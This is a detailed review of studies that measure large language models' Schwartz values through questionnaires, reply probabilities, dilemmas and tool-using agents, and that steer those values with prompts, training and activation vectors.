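A test of conduct needs questions like those users ask, and the researcher has to know which value each answer reflects. Labels based on what a text seems to express can be badly wrong. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked people how similar texts from two existing datasets were to their own thoughts. Only 5% of the texts in one dataset and 10% in the other resembled the thoughts of people who held the value on the label.

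The team therefore used people's own value profiles to label its items. It collected 104 real questions from chatbot logs, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o then wrote five replies to each question. An average of 46 people rated how much they identified with each reply on a six-point scale. All 681 participants also completed the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). If people who care more about security identify more with a reply, that reply becomes an item for security, whatever its wording. The team kept only correlations that were statistically significant and above 0.3.

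Many of these links probably arose by chance. With 520 replies and ten values, the team calculated 5,200 correlations, of which 549 passed the threshold, whether positive or negative. In a sample of 46 people, two unrelated variables correlate this strongly about 4% of the time, which would produce roughly 220 links, so about two in five of the 549 may be accidental. Averaging over many items reduces this noise, but the test is still noisier than its design suggests.

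The team then used six versions of a prompt to ask 44 models to rate the same replies, and centred the scores. Most models ranked benevolence, security and self-direction highest, and tradition, power and achievement lowest. Universalism, which is usually near the top in questionnaires, was close to neutral. Larger models had more distinct priorities, while smaller ones gave all ten values similar scores.

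Apart from universalism, this looks much like the usual questionnaire profile. However, the models were still only giving ratings, and a model can rate a caring reply highly but then write a different one.

### How likely a model is to write a reply

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) used the same replies but calculated how likely each of eight open models was to write them. A reply's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. A value's score is the average of these sums over all the questions that have a reply linked to that value.

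The table shows how closely this order of the ten values matches the order from the 40-item questionnaire. For comparison, it also shows how closely the 40-item and 21-item versions match each other. All figures are Spearman correlations.

| Model | Two questionnaires | Questionnaire and reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.42 | 0.26 |
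| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.85 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.31 |

Questionnaire answers would help considerably in predicting which replies Qwen 2.5 72B is likely to write, but not at all for Qwen3 30B. The average of 0.74 is a generous standard, because the 21-item version is largely a shortened form of the 40-item one. The errors mostly differed in direction between models, so no single correction would fix the questionnaire scores. The exceptions were power, which came out higher in the reply probabilities of all eight models than in their questionnaire answers, and hedonism, which came out lower.

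Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring. Long replies have lower probabilities than short ones, and the published formula doesn't compare a reply with the other replies to the same question. Suppose the only reply linked to power has a log-probability of −70 and its alternative has −60. The only reply linked to benevolence answers a different question and has −200, while its alternative has −220. The model prefers the benevolent reply and avoids the power-seeking one, but power gets the higher score. Subtracting each question's average would give −5 for power and +10 for benevolence. Song and colleagues also tried averaging per token, which removes the effect of length, and questionnaires still agreed much better with each other than with the reply probabilities. Per-token averaging only reduces the problem, because some topics are more predictable than others even per token.

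To check whether the replies measure anything, the researchers identified the links using four-fifths of the human raters and tested them on the remaining fifth. The people in that fifth identified more with the replies that matched their questionnaire profiles, so the items measure something real in people, despite the accidental links. But people rated the replies, while models were scored on their probability of writing them, so the comparison between people and models is also a comparison between two different tasks.

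### Items that reveal what they measure

Song and colleagues argue that questionnaires produce orderly profiles because models can tell what each item is about. When shown an item and the definition of a value, models recognised whether the two belonged together with an F1 score of about 0.7 for the two values questionnaires. For the everyday replies, the score was only 0.09. (Nobody could recognise an accidental link from the text, so this figure partly reflects the noisy labels.)

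On the 40-item questionnaire, the value each item measures explained 53% of the variation in a model's ratings, compared with 23% expected by chance. It explained about 4% of the variation in reply probabilities, as expected by chance.

To test their explanation, the researchers rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious. On a personality questionnaire, for example, they replaced "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share explained fell from 49% to 24% on that questionnaire. The drop on the values questionnaire was smaller, from 53% to 43%, and could be chance (p = 0.078).

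Instruction tuning seems to strengthen models' response to obvious items. In four pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised the share explained from 42% to 61% on the original values items but left it at about 45% on the rewritten ones. It also raised questionnaire scores for prosocial values in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the matching reply probabilities rose in seven and fell in five. A developer using only the questionnaire would conclude that tuning had made the models kinder in nearly every comparison.

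Questionnaire answers and reply probabilities also differ when models play members of a demographic group, such as young or right-wing people. The changes in their answers to the 40-item questionnaire resembled real group differences in the European Social Survey, with an average cosine similarity of 0.60, but the similarity for reply probabilities was −0.03. Han, Choi and colleagues found mismatches with the survey even when they used ordinary ratings. GPT-4o's tradition score was 0.58 points higher when it rated the everyday replies as a man than as a woman, whereas women in the survey scored 0.11 points higher than men. Since GPT-4o was giving ratings, as in a questionnaire, the less obvious items may explain much of the failure that Song and colleagues found with probabilities.

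### Choices in dilemmas

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests explicit decisions using 3,000 Reddit requests for advice about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 each wrote ten possible actions per request, one for each of Schwartz's values. The team arranged these actions into 15,000 questions with four options each.

Ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones, answered these questions and the 40-item questionnaire. The team also recruited 55 Americans, who completed the questionnaire and 120 questions each, and kept the 47 who passed its attention checks. The share of choices that went to each value, minus the 10% expected from random choice, gives a profile of enacted values. The table compares the average profiles:

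| Profiles compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Models' questionnaire answers and their choices | 0.32 |
| People's questionnaire answers and their choices | 0.41 |
| Models' and people's questionnaire answers | 0.91 |
| Models' and people's choices | 0.99 |

Huang, Qin and colleagues call the first two figures the knowledge-action gap. Each is a correlation across only ten values, so the 95% intervals are roughly −0.4 to 0.8 for models and −0.3 to 0.8 for people. The data can't show that people act on their stated values more consistently than models do.

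Surprisingly, the average choices of 47 strangers predicted the models' choices far better than the models' own questionnaire answers did. The models' choices correlated with each other at 0.99 or above, while correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The researchers conclude that alignment training has made models' values converge.

A simpler explanation is that some options are better advice. In the published example, a separated parent is upset that their son's father plans to introduce the boy to his new partner without discussing it. One option is to use one's position as a parent to insist on being consulted, and another is to propose a meeting to review their agreement. Most people would suggest the meeting, however much they care about power. If the option written for power is usually worse advice, models and people will both avoid it, and their average profiles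 will look alike. Individual people's profiles would still differ, partly because each person answered far fewer questions and people gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69% of the time.

Four models correctly chose the option that best fitted a named value 88.7% of the time, so the gap does not arise because models fail to recognise the values. Scores were also steadier for the dilemmas than for the questionnaire, varying by about 2.5% of their average across five versions of the prompt, compared with 9.3%.

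### Advice in the model's own words

Users usually receive written advice rather than a choice of four options. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) asked models which of the ten values their advice should encourage or discourage in a given situation, then had them write the advice, either immediately or after four steps of reasoning. This is an easier test than a general questionnaire, because the model states its values for the same situation in which it gives advice.

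A value rater built on GPT-4.1 models judged which values the advice encouraged or discouraged. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The next table shows how well stated values matched the advice in 500 situations, as F1 scores:

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
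| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

All the scores are above the roughly 0.30 that random labels would give. Reasoning lowered the match in three models and raised it in Gemini 3 Flash, so it doesn't reliably bring a model's advice closer to its stated values. The practical effect is small. On the full set of 4,941 situations, GPT-4o's advice differed from its stated values by an average of 3.4 steps per reply without reasoning and 3.6 with it. One step is the difference between encouraging a value and staying neutral.

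Rakshit and colleagues use the term pseudo-deliberation for reasoning that looks principled but does not lead to matching advice. They note that GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning and left them out of the advice. But leaving out a consideration after weighing it is a normal result of deliberation. The scoring also counts an absent value as neutral, so a short reply can't match a statement that seven values deserve encouragement. The low scores therefore reflect both real contradictions and short replies.

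Unstable answers probably don't explain the gap between the values models state and the advice they give. When the team varied the prompt that asked for stated values, GPT-4o-mini's answers agreed 92.27% of the time. Checking GPT-4o's final advice against its stated values and rewriting it raised the model's score from 0.451 to as much as 0.577, while revising only the reasoning brought it to 0.444 at best. The same kind of rater guided and scored the rewriting, which favours the method. However, in blind comparisons, human judges also preferred the rewritten advice about two-thirds of the time, excluding ties.

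Much ordinary advice can serve several values at once. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made this harder by writing dilemmas that set values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle against each other. Matching power and achievement against benevolence and universalism gives four pairs. Matching self-direction, stimulation and hedonism against security, conformity and tradition gives nine more. The researchers dropped hedonism against security because they see hedonism as conflicting mainly with conformity and tradition, which left 12 pairs.

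Each pair of values has a public, a professional and a personal dilemma. In one public dilemma, a country plans a river project that would secure its regional dominance but devastate ecosystems downstream, so power conflicts with universalism. GPT-4o turned the 36 dilemma outlines into detailed questions and scored the replies of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

The paper gives full rankings for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max. Both models ranked security, universalism and benevolence in the top three and power and hedonism in the bottom two, so they favoured other people's welfare over status and success. Neither consistently favoured openness or conservation, since self-direction ranked below security but above conformity and tradition. The rankings come from average scores rather than direct comparisons, so they are weak evidence of how the models would choose between two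 values that no dilemma set against each other, such as security and universalism.

Compared with the same models' answers to the 40-item questionnaire, the dilemmas changed the relative position of most values:

| Value | Average change, in points on a six-point scale | Models that moved in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
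| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a move from abstract ideals to pragmatic priorities. The changes may also depend on how they wrote the dilemmas. If conforming in them usually means obeying a bad rule, for example, a model's conformity score will fall regardless of its general priorities.

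In another version, the prompt warned that delay would cause systemic failure and demanded an immediate choice. Security rose and hedonism fell in all ten models. A warning of systemic failure is a good reason to care more about security, so the change may reflect a sensible response to the situation rather than the models' underlying priorities.

### Agents that use tools

An agent is a model that can act through software, for example by looking up and changing records over many steps. A program called a harness passes the model's commands to the software and returns the results. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 394 simulated software environments and 4,335 tasks, each with a conflict between two values that the instructions do not mention. The tasks cover 28 value systems, including the ten values of the PVQ.

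Every task has two reference solutions, one for each value. Psychologists checked both solutions and a list of observable actions that indicate one value or the other. A language model compares what the agent did with this list and scores each item from 0 to 2. The researchers then rank the values with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each value a strength θ and sets the probability that value *v* wins against value *u* at θ*ᵥ*/(θ*ᵥ* + θ*ᵤ*). A value with strength 3 should win against one with strength 1 in 75% of tasks.

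The team ran 14 models with the same simple harness. On the PVQ values, security was among the top three for ten of them, and benevolence was typically among the bottom three. That differs from most of the other tests, as the next table shows, although each row covers different models:

| Study | What the models did | Highest values | Lowest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Qin and colleagues | completed the 40-item questionnaire | self-direction, universalism, benevolence | power, achievement, tradition |
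| Han, Choi and colleagues | rated everyday replies | benevolence, security, self-direction | tradition, power, achievement |
| Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (two models) | responded to value conflicts | security, universalism, benevolence | power, hedonism |
| Dong and colleagues | carried out tasks with tools | security, universalism, self-direction | benevolence, conformity, hedonism |

Benevolence may rank so low because it concerns the welfare of people one is close to, and an agent that manages records has few chances to show it. Checking permissions or keeping a backup easily counts as security. The ranking may also rest on few tasks for each pair of conflicting values. If the tasks are spread evenly, each value system has about 155, and ten values form 45 pairs, so each pair has three or four tasks.

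Dong and colleagues also gave four models the same conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as tasks with tools, and the resulting profiles differed markedly. This comparison is useful because only the format changes. The profiles also shifted when the researchers changed the harness, so a profile of a model does not fully describe the products that other companies build with it.

### People, noise and tests that resemble questionnaires

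People don't always act on their stated values either, as the correlation of 0.41 in the dilemmas suggests, so it would be unfair to demand a perfect match from models. But a questionnaire that poorly predicts what people do is no more informative when a model completes it, and a developer still needs to know what the model will do.

Single actions are also a noisy measure of values, because each depends on many other things. Suppose that a value and the related conduct have a true correlation of 0.6, that the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.64 (the average for the 40-item version in people), and that any two relevant actions correlate at only 0.1. The reliability of *k* actions together is then 0.1*k*/(1 + 0.1(*k* − 1)), and the correlation a researcher should expect to observe is

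0.6 × √(0.64 × reliability of the actions)

That gives a correlation of 0.15 for one action, 0.35 for ten and 0.44 for fifty. A link can therefore be fairly strong even when the measured correlation is weak. This may explain some of the gap in people, who each answered about a hundred dilemmas and often changed their answers. It is a poor explanation for the models in the same study, because most of them answered all 15,000 questions and gave very stable choices.

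Some tests of behaviour also resemble questionnaires. Song and colleagues criticise earlier studies for this, and for using items that nobody had shown to measure the intended value. The multiple-choice dilemmas have a similar weakness, since the option for tradition in the published example mentions family traditions. A match between two such tests might only show that a model responds to the same words in both. The tasks with tools are better in this respect because they don't state the conflict, but a language model still has to judge which value an action expresses.

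Nearly all these studies check whether values keep the same order within a profile, but someone choosing between two chatbots needs to know whether the one with the higher security score gives more cautious advice. The earlier comparison of 17 models came closer to testing this, and questionnaires were much worse than ratings of free text at predicting which models did better on a safety benchmark. The Reddit dilemmas can't test this, because the ten models chose so similarly that there was almost no difference to predict.

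## Steering values with prompts

A developer can change the advice a chatbot gives without retraining it. The easiest way is to add a sentence or two to the prompt telling the model which value to favour. Researchers call deliberately changing the values a model expresses *steering*. Prompts can clearly change a model's answers to questionnaires, but it is harder to show that they change one chosen value, by the intended amount, in the text the model writes.

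### What a prompt can say about a value

The table shows five ways to put a value into a prompt:

| What the prompt contains | Invented example for security |
|---|---|
| Name | Write a reply that aligns with security. |
| Definition | You value security, which means safety and stability for yourself and society. |
| Character | You are a person who values security and is careful and protective. |
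| Full profile | Your priorities out of 6 are security 6, tradition 5, power 3 and stimulation 1. |
| Self-description | I keep savings for emergencies and read every contract twice. |

If a prompt gives only a value's name, the model has to infer what the value covers. A definition reduces that uncertainty but may also mention neighbouring values. Only a full profile specifies what should happen to the other values. A self-description may never name the value, so researchers usually have to search for wording that works.

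### Does the target value go up?

*Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2025) tested prompts that give only a value's name. Wizard-Vicuna 13B, an open model without the usual safety guardrails, wrote the next turn in each of 1,000 everyday dialogues. The baseline prompt asked for a short response, and the steering prompt asked for a short response that aligned with a named value. The test was repeated for all ten of Schwartz's values.

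A classifier judged whether the value was present in the last two turns of the original dialogue, then in the last turn together with the new reply. Each dialogue counts as a gain (*G*) if the value appears only afterwards, as retained (*R*) if it is there both times, as a loss (*L*) if it disappears, and as neutral (*N*) if it is never there. The score for a value is

*S* = *G* + *R* − *L* − 0.5*N*

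A neutral result lowers *S* less than a loss does, because some values don't fit some conversations. The researchers then rescale *S* so that the worst possible result is 0 and the best is 1.

For self-direction, the steering prompt produced 550 gains, 292 retained, 18 losses and 140 neutral results, so *S* is 754. *S* could range from −655 to 1,000, which gives a rescaled score of 1,409/1,655, or 0.85. The baseline prompt scored 0.39. The average score over all ten values rose from 0.57 to 0.83.

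With these weights, the rescaled score is a weighted share of the dialogues that end with the value present, where dialogues that already had the value count a third more. The unweighted share rose from 55% to 82%. Conformity improved least, from 0.44 to 0.54. Universalism gained only 0.12, but it started at 0.81 and had little room to rise.

The result depends heavily on the classifier, which had an F1 score of 0.66 on its own test data. Before any steering, it detected an average of four of the ten values in two turns of ordinary conversation, so it may detect values that aren't there. It might also respond to words closely related to a value's name, which a model is likely to use when told to express that value.

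*Value Portrait*, by Han and colleagues, tested replies more strictly, by whether people who hold a value identify with them more than others do, and the results were much less encouraging. The team first had GPT-4o write replies that each targeted a particular value, and only 11.25% matched their target. They then settled on everyday replies that GPT-4o wrote without targets. In that final set, about 10.6% of all possible links between a reply and a value passed the threshold, counting links in either direction. If the threshold was the same both times, targeting a value made almost no difference. A reply that a classifier labels as expressing a value can therefore fail to appeal to people who hold that value.

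Questionnaire answers are much easier to shift. In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince gave GPT-4o mini 20 characters to play, two for each of the ten values. For example, one prompt described an individual who values power and added three descriptive words, while a reversed version described someone who does not value power. The model completed the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire 300 times as each character, with all the items in one prompt.

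The team compared these answers with those of a "neutral individual" on 17 of the 19 narrower values. On all 17, the character who held the value scored higher than the neutral one, and the reversed character scored lower. The model had to rate how well each statement reflected the personality it had been given, so it could succeed by matching statements to the description, which is closer to reading comprehension than to acting on a value.

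Hyland and colleagues chose the descriptive words partly with a program that compares word meanings, so some were odd. The hedonism character was "characterised by moral philosophy, ethical motive, sexual activity", yet it scored far above the neutral character on hedonism. The value's name probably caused most of this difference. Bad descriptors could still make a character fail. The character who did not value achievement was described as "incapable" and "stupid", and seems to have given every item one of the two lowest ratings, which Hyland and colleagues count as a failure.

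### What happens to the other values

If a model has learned how values relate to each other, a prompt that strengthens one value should also strengthen its neighbours on the circle and weaken its opposites. This change in the untargeted values is called cross-value transfer.

Han and colleagues tested it by telling GPT-4o that it valued one of the ten values, with a definition, and asking it to rate the replies in *Value Portrait*. When they aimed at power, power rose by 0.55 points, neighbouring achievement rose by 0.49 and universalism, on the opposite side, fell by 1.10. Averaging their published results for all ten prompts by distance around the circle gives this pattern:

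| Steps from the target value | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| 0 (the target itself) | +0.47 |
| 1 | +0.25 |
| 2 | −0.02 |
| 3 | +0.03 |
| 4 | −0.23 |
| 5 (directly opposite) | −0.18 |

The averages broadly follow the theory, but the targeted value rose more than any other for only four of the ten prompts: universalism, power, hedonism and self-direction. Among the exceptions, Han and colleagues emphasise benevolence, which rose by 0.11 when they targeted it, while security rose by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence.

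Their other results suggest a different explanation. They also gave GPT-4o demographic profiles, such as an age group, a religion or an income level. Every profile lowered benevolence and nearly all raised security, so adding a profile seems to have this effect regardless of its content. Comparing the ten value prompts with each other removes this shared effect. Among them, the benevolence prompt gave the highest benevolence score, though only narrowly.

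The results for the security prompt fit the circle less well. The prompt raised self-direction (by 0.84) more than security (by 0.56), even though the two values are on opposite sides of the circle. Since many of the links between replies and values in *Value Portrait* probably arose by chance, this could be a fault in the items rather than in the model.

Hyland and colleagues found a more orderly pattern in questionnaire answers. The characters who valued conformity, security and tradition gave similar answers to those who did not value self-direction or stimulation. The character who valued power answered like those who did not value benevolence or universalism. However, part of this pattern came from the prompts. They described someone who does not value self-direction with words including "dependant" and "subordinate", which already suggest conformity.

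### Stronger and weaker instructions

A developer may want to make a model slightly more cautious without making it overly focused on safety. That requires a measure of how strongly a reply expresses a value. Asking a language model to rate this as a number works poorly. In *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), several models rated the same texts from −10 to 10, and for 48% of the texts they disagreed on whether the text supported or opposed the value.

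Kim and colleagues therefore had models rank texts against each other. They took about 10,000 texts for each value and combined many small rankings with a Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to longer lists. Each text *i* has a hidden intensity θ*ᵢ*, and its chance of coming first among a set of texts is

exp(θ*ᵢ*) / (sum of exp(θ) over all texts in the set)

The formula then applies again to the remaining texts. Suppose three texts have exp(θ) values of 4, 2 and 1. The chance of ranking them in that order is 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%, while the chance of the reverse order is 1/7 × 2/6, or 5%. The researchers find the intensities that make the observed rankings most likely, then convert those intensities to a scale from −10 to 10.

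A judge model scores a new reply by ranking it among five reference texts of known intensity, and repeats this three times with different references. Ranking reduced disagreement about direction from 48% to 29% and matched the order in human labels 84% of the time, compared with 77% for ratings. The score is still a rough measure of any single reply, because rewording the judge's prompt changed it by an average of 2.3 points.

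The team then told ten models to strongly value, slightly value, slightly reject or strongly reject each of 32 values from four theories, and scored their replies to 500 questions. If models followed these instructions evenly, the four levels would produce four regular steps. They rarely did:

| Response to the instructions | Models |
|---|---|
| Hardly moved, especially when told to reject a value | Phi-4, Claude 4 Sonnet |
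| Moved up more readily than down | Qwen3 32B, GPT-OSS 20B |
| Moved moderately in both directions | GPT-4.1, Mistral Small 3.1 |
| Moved strongly, including large drops | Grok 4, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4 32B |

Prompting Claude or Phi-4 to strongly reject benevolence barely changed how much benevolence the model expressed. A company might want this resistance in a public chatbot, but it would hinder a researcher who needs a selfish character for a simulation.

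The effect also depended on the value. Hedonism rose when the prompt asked for more of it but was hard to lower. Security mostly moved down, probably because the models already expressed it strongly. Conformity barely moved in either direction. It had also improved least in Abbo and Belpaeme's test, yet it moved easily in Hyland and colleagues' questionnaires. Questionnaires include direct questions about conformity, whereas a short reply to a question may offer no natural opportunity to express it. Chetvergov and colleagues also found that value raters often mistake conformity for security, which could hide some of the effect.

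Prompts that set several values at once worked best when the values were compatible. Asking for one value strongly and a similar one weakly produced roughly that mixture, but with opposed values, models tended to favour one at the other's expense. When Kim and colleagues set five values together, the settings were not independent, because the only value marked "strongly values" largely determined the result. For example, telling a model to strongly value universalism and strongly reject benevolence usually pushed benevolence only towards neutral.

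Value profiles can still help models predict a group's opinions. Kim and colleagues built value profiles for 22 demographic groups from 5% of the answers in an opinion survey, then had models predict each group's most common answers to the other questions. Adding a profile of Schwartz's values to a prompt that otherwise named only the group raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.6% for Qwen3, from 53.2% to 57.8% for Phi-4 and from 57.5% to 58.2% for GLM-4.

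### From questionnaires to other tasks

*IROTE* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *superficial elicitation* for prompts that change a model's questionnaire answers but not its behaviour in more complex tasks. Its solution is a short first-person self-description, such as "I mediate conflicts to maintain harmonious team dynamics" for the value of security.

The method searches for such a text in several steps. GPT-4o first writes ten candidates. The model to be steered then condenses them into a text that keeps what they have in common. With this text in its prompt, it answers sample questions several times, and an evaluator scores how clearly the answers show the target value. The model uses the scores to write new candidates, and the best one goes into the next round. The search lasts five rounds and limits the text to 50 tokens. Formally, it maximises

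compactness + β × evocativeness

where compactness measures how well the text captures what the candidates share, evocativeness measures how strongly the resulting answers indicate the value, and β is 1 in the experiments.

For Schwartz's values, the search used two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Bai and colleagues then tested the texts on an older Schwartz survey and on written answers about controversial topics. The table compares the texts with the unsteered model and with invented life stories, another way to create a character. Higher scores are better.

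| Model | Survey: unsteered / life story / IROTE | Written answers: unsteered / life story / IROTE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.41 / 8.10 / 8.16 | 32.7 / 72.4 / 80.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.78 / 8.50 / 8.36 | 32.5 / 43.6 / 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 7.01 / 8.59 / 8.45 | 33.6 / 93.1 / 91.5 |

After steering, Mistral and GPT-4o had nearly the same survey scores but very different scores for written answers. Mistral's writing was harder to steer, which a survey alone would not have shown.

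The refined texts had the highest average score across all tests for each model, but their lead over the next-best method was small, from 1.1 points out of 100 for GPT-4o to 3.7 for Mistral. The main comparison also doesn't include a prompt that simply states the value and its definition, so it doesn't show whether five rounds of searching work better than a single well-written sentence.

Most of these experiments test only one reply or questionnaire. In Kovač and colleagues' longer conversations, the characters' value profiles converged. A prompt that works on the first reply may therefore lose its effect later, particularly if the user keeps arguing for the opposite value.

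### How training can make prompts less effective

Whether a prompt works also depends on the model's training. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied this with questions based on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which include individualism versus collectivism. Each question describes an everyday decision and offers two reasonable actions, one for each end of a dimension. The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each end and tested them repeatedly during training.

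They distinguish *default collapse*, in which a model nearly always takes the trained side when the prompt expresses no preference, from *steerability loss*, in which it also stops following explicit instructions to take the other side. Default collapse doesn't have to lead to steerability loss, since a model could recommend individualist choices by default and still give good collectivist advice on request.

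Ordinary training on example answers quickly caused default collapse. After a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, two areas the researchers had left out of training. Reward-based training can have a similar effect even when one side earns only slightly more reward. In theory, it multiplies the odds of the preferred side by at least exp(βΔ), where Δ is the gap in reward and β is how strongly training optimizes for reward. If a model starts out evenly split and the gap is 0.1, a β of 10 raises the preferred side to at least 73%, and a β of 50 raises it to over 99%.

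Steerability fell more gradually but was near zero for Llama 3.1 by the end of training. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed instructions for both sides, so a model that always chose the trained side would score zero even though it followed half the instructions.

The experiment shows that training can reduce a model's steerability and how that loss develops. It doesn't show how much steerability commercial chatbots lose between the base model and the instruction-tuned one, because Dierking and colleagues did not compare the two. They also say that their one-sided training is not meant to represent deployed models, whose training combines many goals.

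To find out why steering failed, the researchers asked the models which answer expressed a given side, without asking them to adopt it. The models also failed this recognition test on most of the questions where steering had failed, so refusal explained only a small share of the failures. A short round of training on recognition questions raised Llama 3.1's recognition and steerability from near zero to over 90%, while the model mostly kept its trained default.

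This fast recovery suggests that the model had not lost the concept of collectivism. It may have learned to pick one kind of answer regardless of the prompt. In free-form answers, some versions that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it, which supports this reading, but that ability also declined with more training. The researchers also acknowledge that the recognition and steering prompts were worded similarly, so training on one may have directly taught the other.

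Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent default collapse. The developer sets a target mix of perspectives, and training penalises the model when its replies drift from that mix. In two preliminary tests, the method moved replies closer to the target on one dimension while the model learned the rewarded side of another dimension. The tests don't show whether the method also preserves steerability.

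### Why an earlier test found no steering

Better models probably don't explain why these prompts worked when Moore and colleagues' bare value names had failed in 2024. Wizard-Vicuna 13B responded to value names even though it is older and much smaller than Llama 3 70B, which Moore and colleagues used.

The wording of the prompt is a more plausible explanation. Abbo and Belpaeme also used only the value's name, so a definition isn't essential, but they instructed the model to write a reply that aligned with the value. A prompt that only puts the name beside a questionnaire item doesn't include an instruction for how to use it.

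The studies also used different standards of success. Abbo and Belpaeme counted only whether the target value appeared, so a prompt that strengthened every value would have done well. Moore and colleagues required the matching name to have more effect than an unrelated one. Han and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison without the ceiling that limited Moore and colleagues' measure. In six of the ten cases, the prompt for a value raised it more than any of the other nine prompts did, so steering was only partly specific to its target, even with definitions and a newer model.

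Existing studies differ in both the wording of the prompt and the measure of values, so the effects of the two can't be separated. A test that isolates wording would give one model the same items with a value's name alone, an instruction containing the name, and an instruction with a definition, then record how all ten values change in each case.

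## Steering values through a model's internal activations

Besides prompting a model, researchers with access to its internals can steer it by changing its activations, the numbers it computes as it generates text. They can also examine the activations to check whether the model arranges values in a pattern similar to Schwartz's circle. Companies rarely give outsiders this access, so the experiments use open models, mostly small ones.

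### From activations to a steering vector

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, 3,584 of them in Qwen2.5 7B. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*, and the numbers at a given layer are the model's *activations* there. After the last layer, the model uses the latest token's list to compute the probability of each possible next token.

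A list of 3,584 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. Steering relies on the assumption that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in this space. To find the direction for a value, *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* averages the activations over all the tokens of each reply, then compares two groups of replies:

*v* = (average for replies that express the value) − (average for replies that do not)

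The result, *v*, is the steering vector. While the model generates text, the researchers add it to the activations *a* at one layer, for every token:

new *a* = *a* + α*v*

Here α sets the strength, and a negative α weakens the value. In this invented example, the model has only two numbers per token:

| Invented reply | Topic | Expresses security? | Average activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | jobs | yes | (4, 5) |
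| B | health | yes | (−2, 3) |
| C | jobs | no | (3, 1) |
| D | health | no | (−1, 1) |

The average is (1, 4) for the replies that express security and (1, 1) for the others, so *v* is (0, 3). With α = 2, an activation of (4, 1) becomes (4, 7). The first number depends on the topic and cancels out because each group has one reply about jobs and one about health. If only the replies about jobs expressed security, the vector would also push the model towards talking about jobs.

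A larger steering strength α has a stronger effect but eventually damages the model's other abilities. For Qwen2.5 7B, the team used α = 4, the highest strength that lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by fewer than five points.

### Values with and without a prompt

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* mainly examines whether a model expresses a value in the same way internally with and without a prompt asking for it. The researchers took 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations. Models answered them once without special instructions and once with an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o mini then sorted the replies into those that expressed the value and those that did not, which gave an unprompted and a prompted vector for each value. The two groups of replies largely answer different questions, so topics may not cancel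 out as neatly as in the example.

The team made the vectors from English text and tested them in five languages. The table shows how much the target value rose in Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over the ten values. The questionnaire has a scale from 1 to 6, and GPT-4o scored the free answers from 0 to 10.

| Language of the test | Questionnaire: unprompted / prompted vector | Free answers: unprompted / prompted vector |
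|---|---|---|
| English | +1.86 / +2.44 | +1.03 / +1.12 |
| Chinese | +1.37 / +1.49 | +0.85 / +0.80 |
| Spanish | +2.13 / +2.71 | +1.01 / +1.23 |
| French | +2.05 / +2.46 | +1.06 / +1.27 |
| Korean | +1.29 / +1.95 | +0.93 / +0.78 |

The vectors do more than promote English words. On average, they moved questionnaire answers by 35% to 44% of the scale, but free-form answers by about 10%. The team chose a layer and strength that worked well on the questionnaire, which favours the questionnaire result. The vectors also affected behaviour in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games. Steering towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering towards benevolence reduced both.

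The two vectors for a value point in partly the same direction. To see what each contributes alone, the researchers removed from each the part that lies along the other. For example, if the prompted vector were (4, 3) and the unprompted one (2, 0), the prompted vector's remainder would be (0, 3). The remainders of the prompted vectors raised questionnaire scores by 1.62 points, compared with 0.47 for the unprompted ones. In free answers the two were almost equal, at 0.52 and 0.48, so the prompted vectors' extra strength showed up mainly on the questionnaire.

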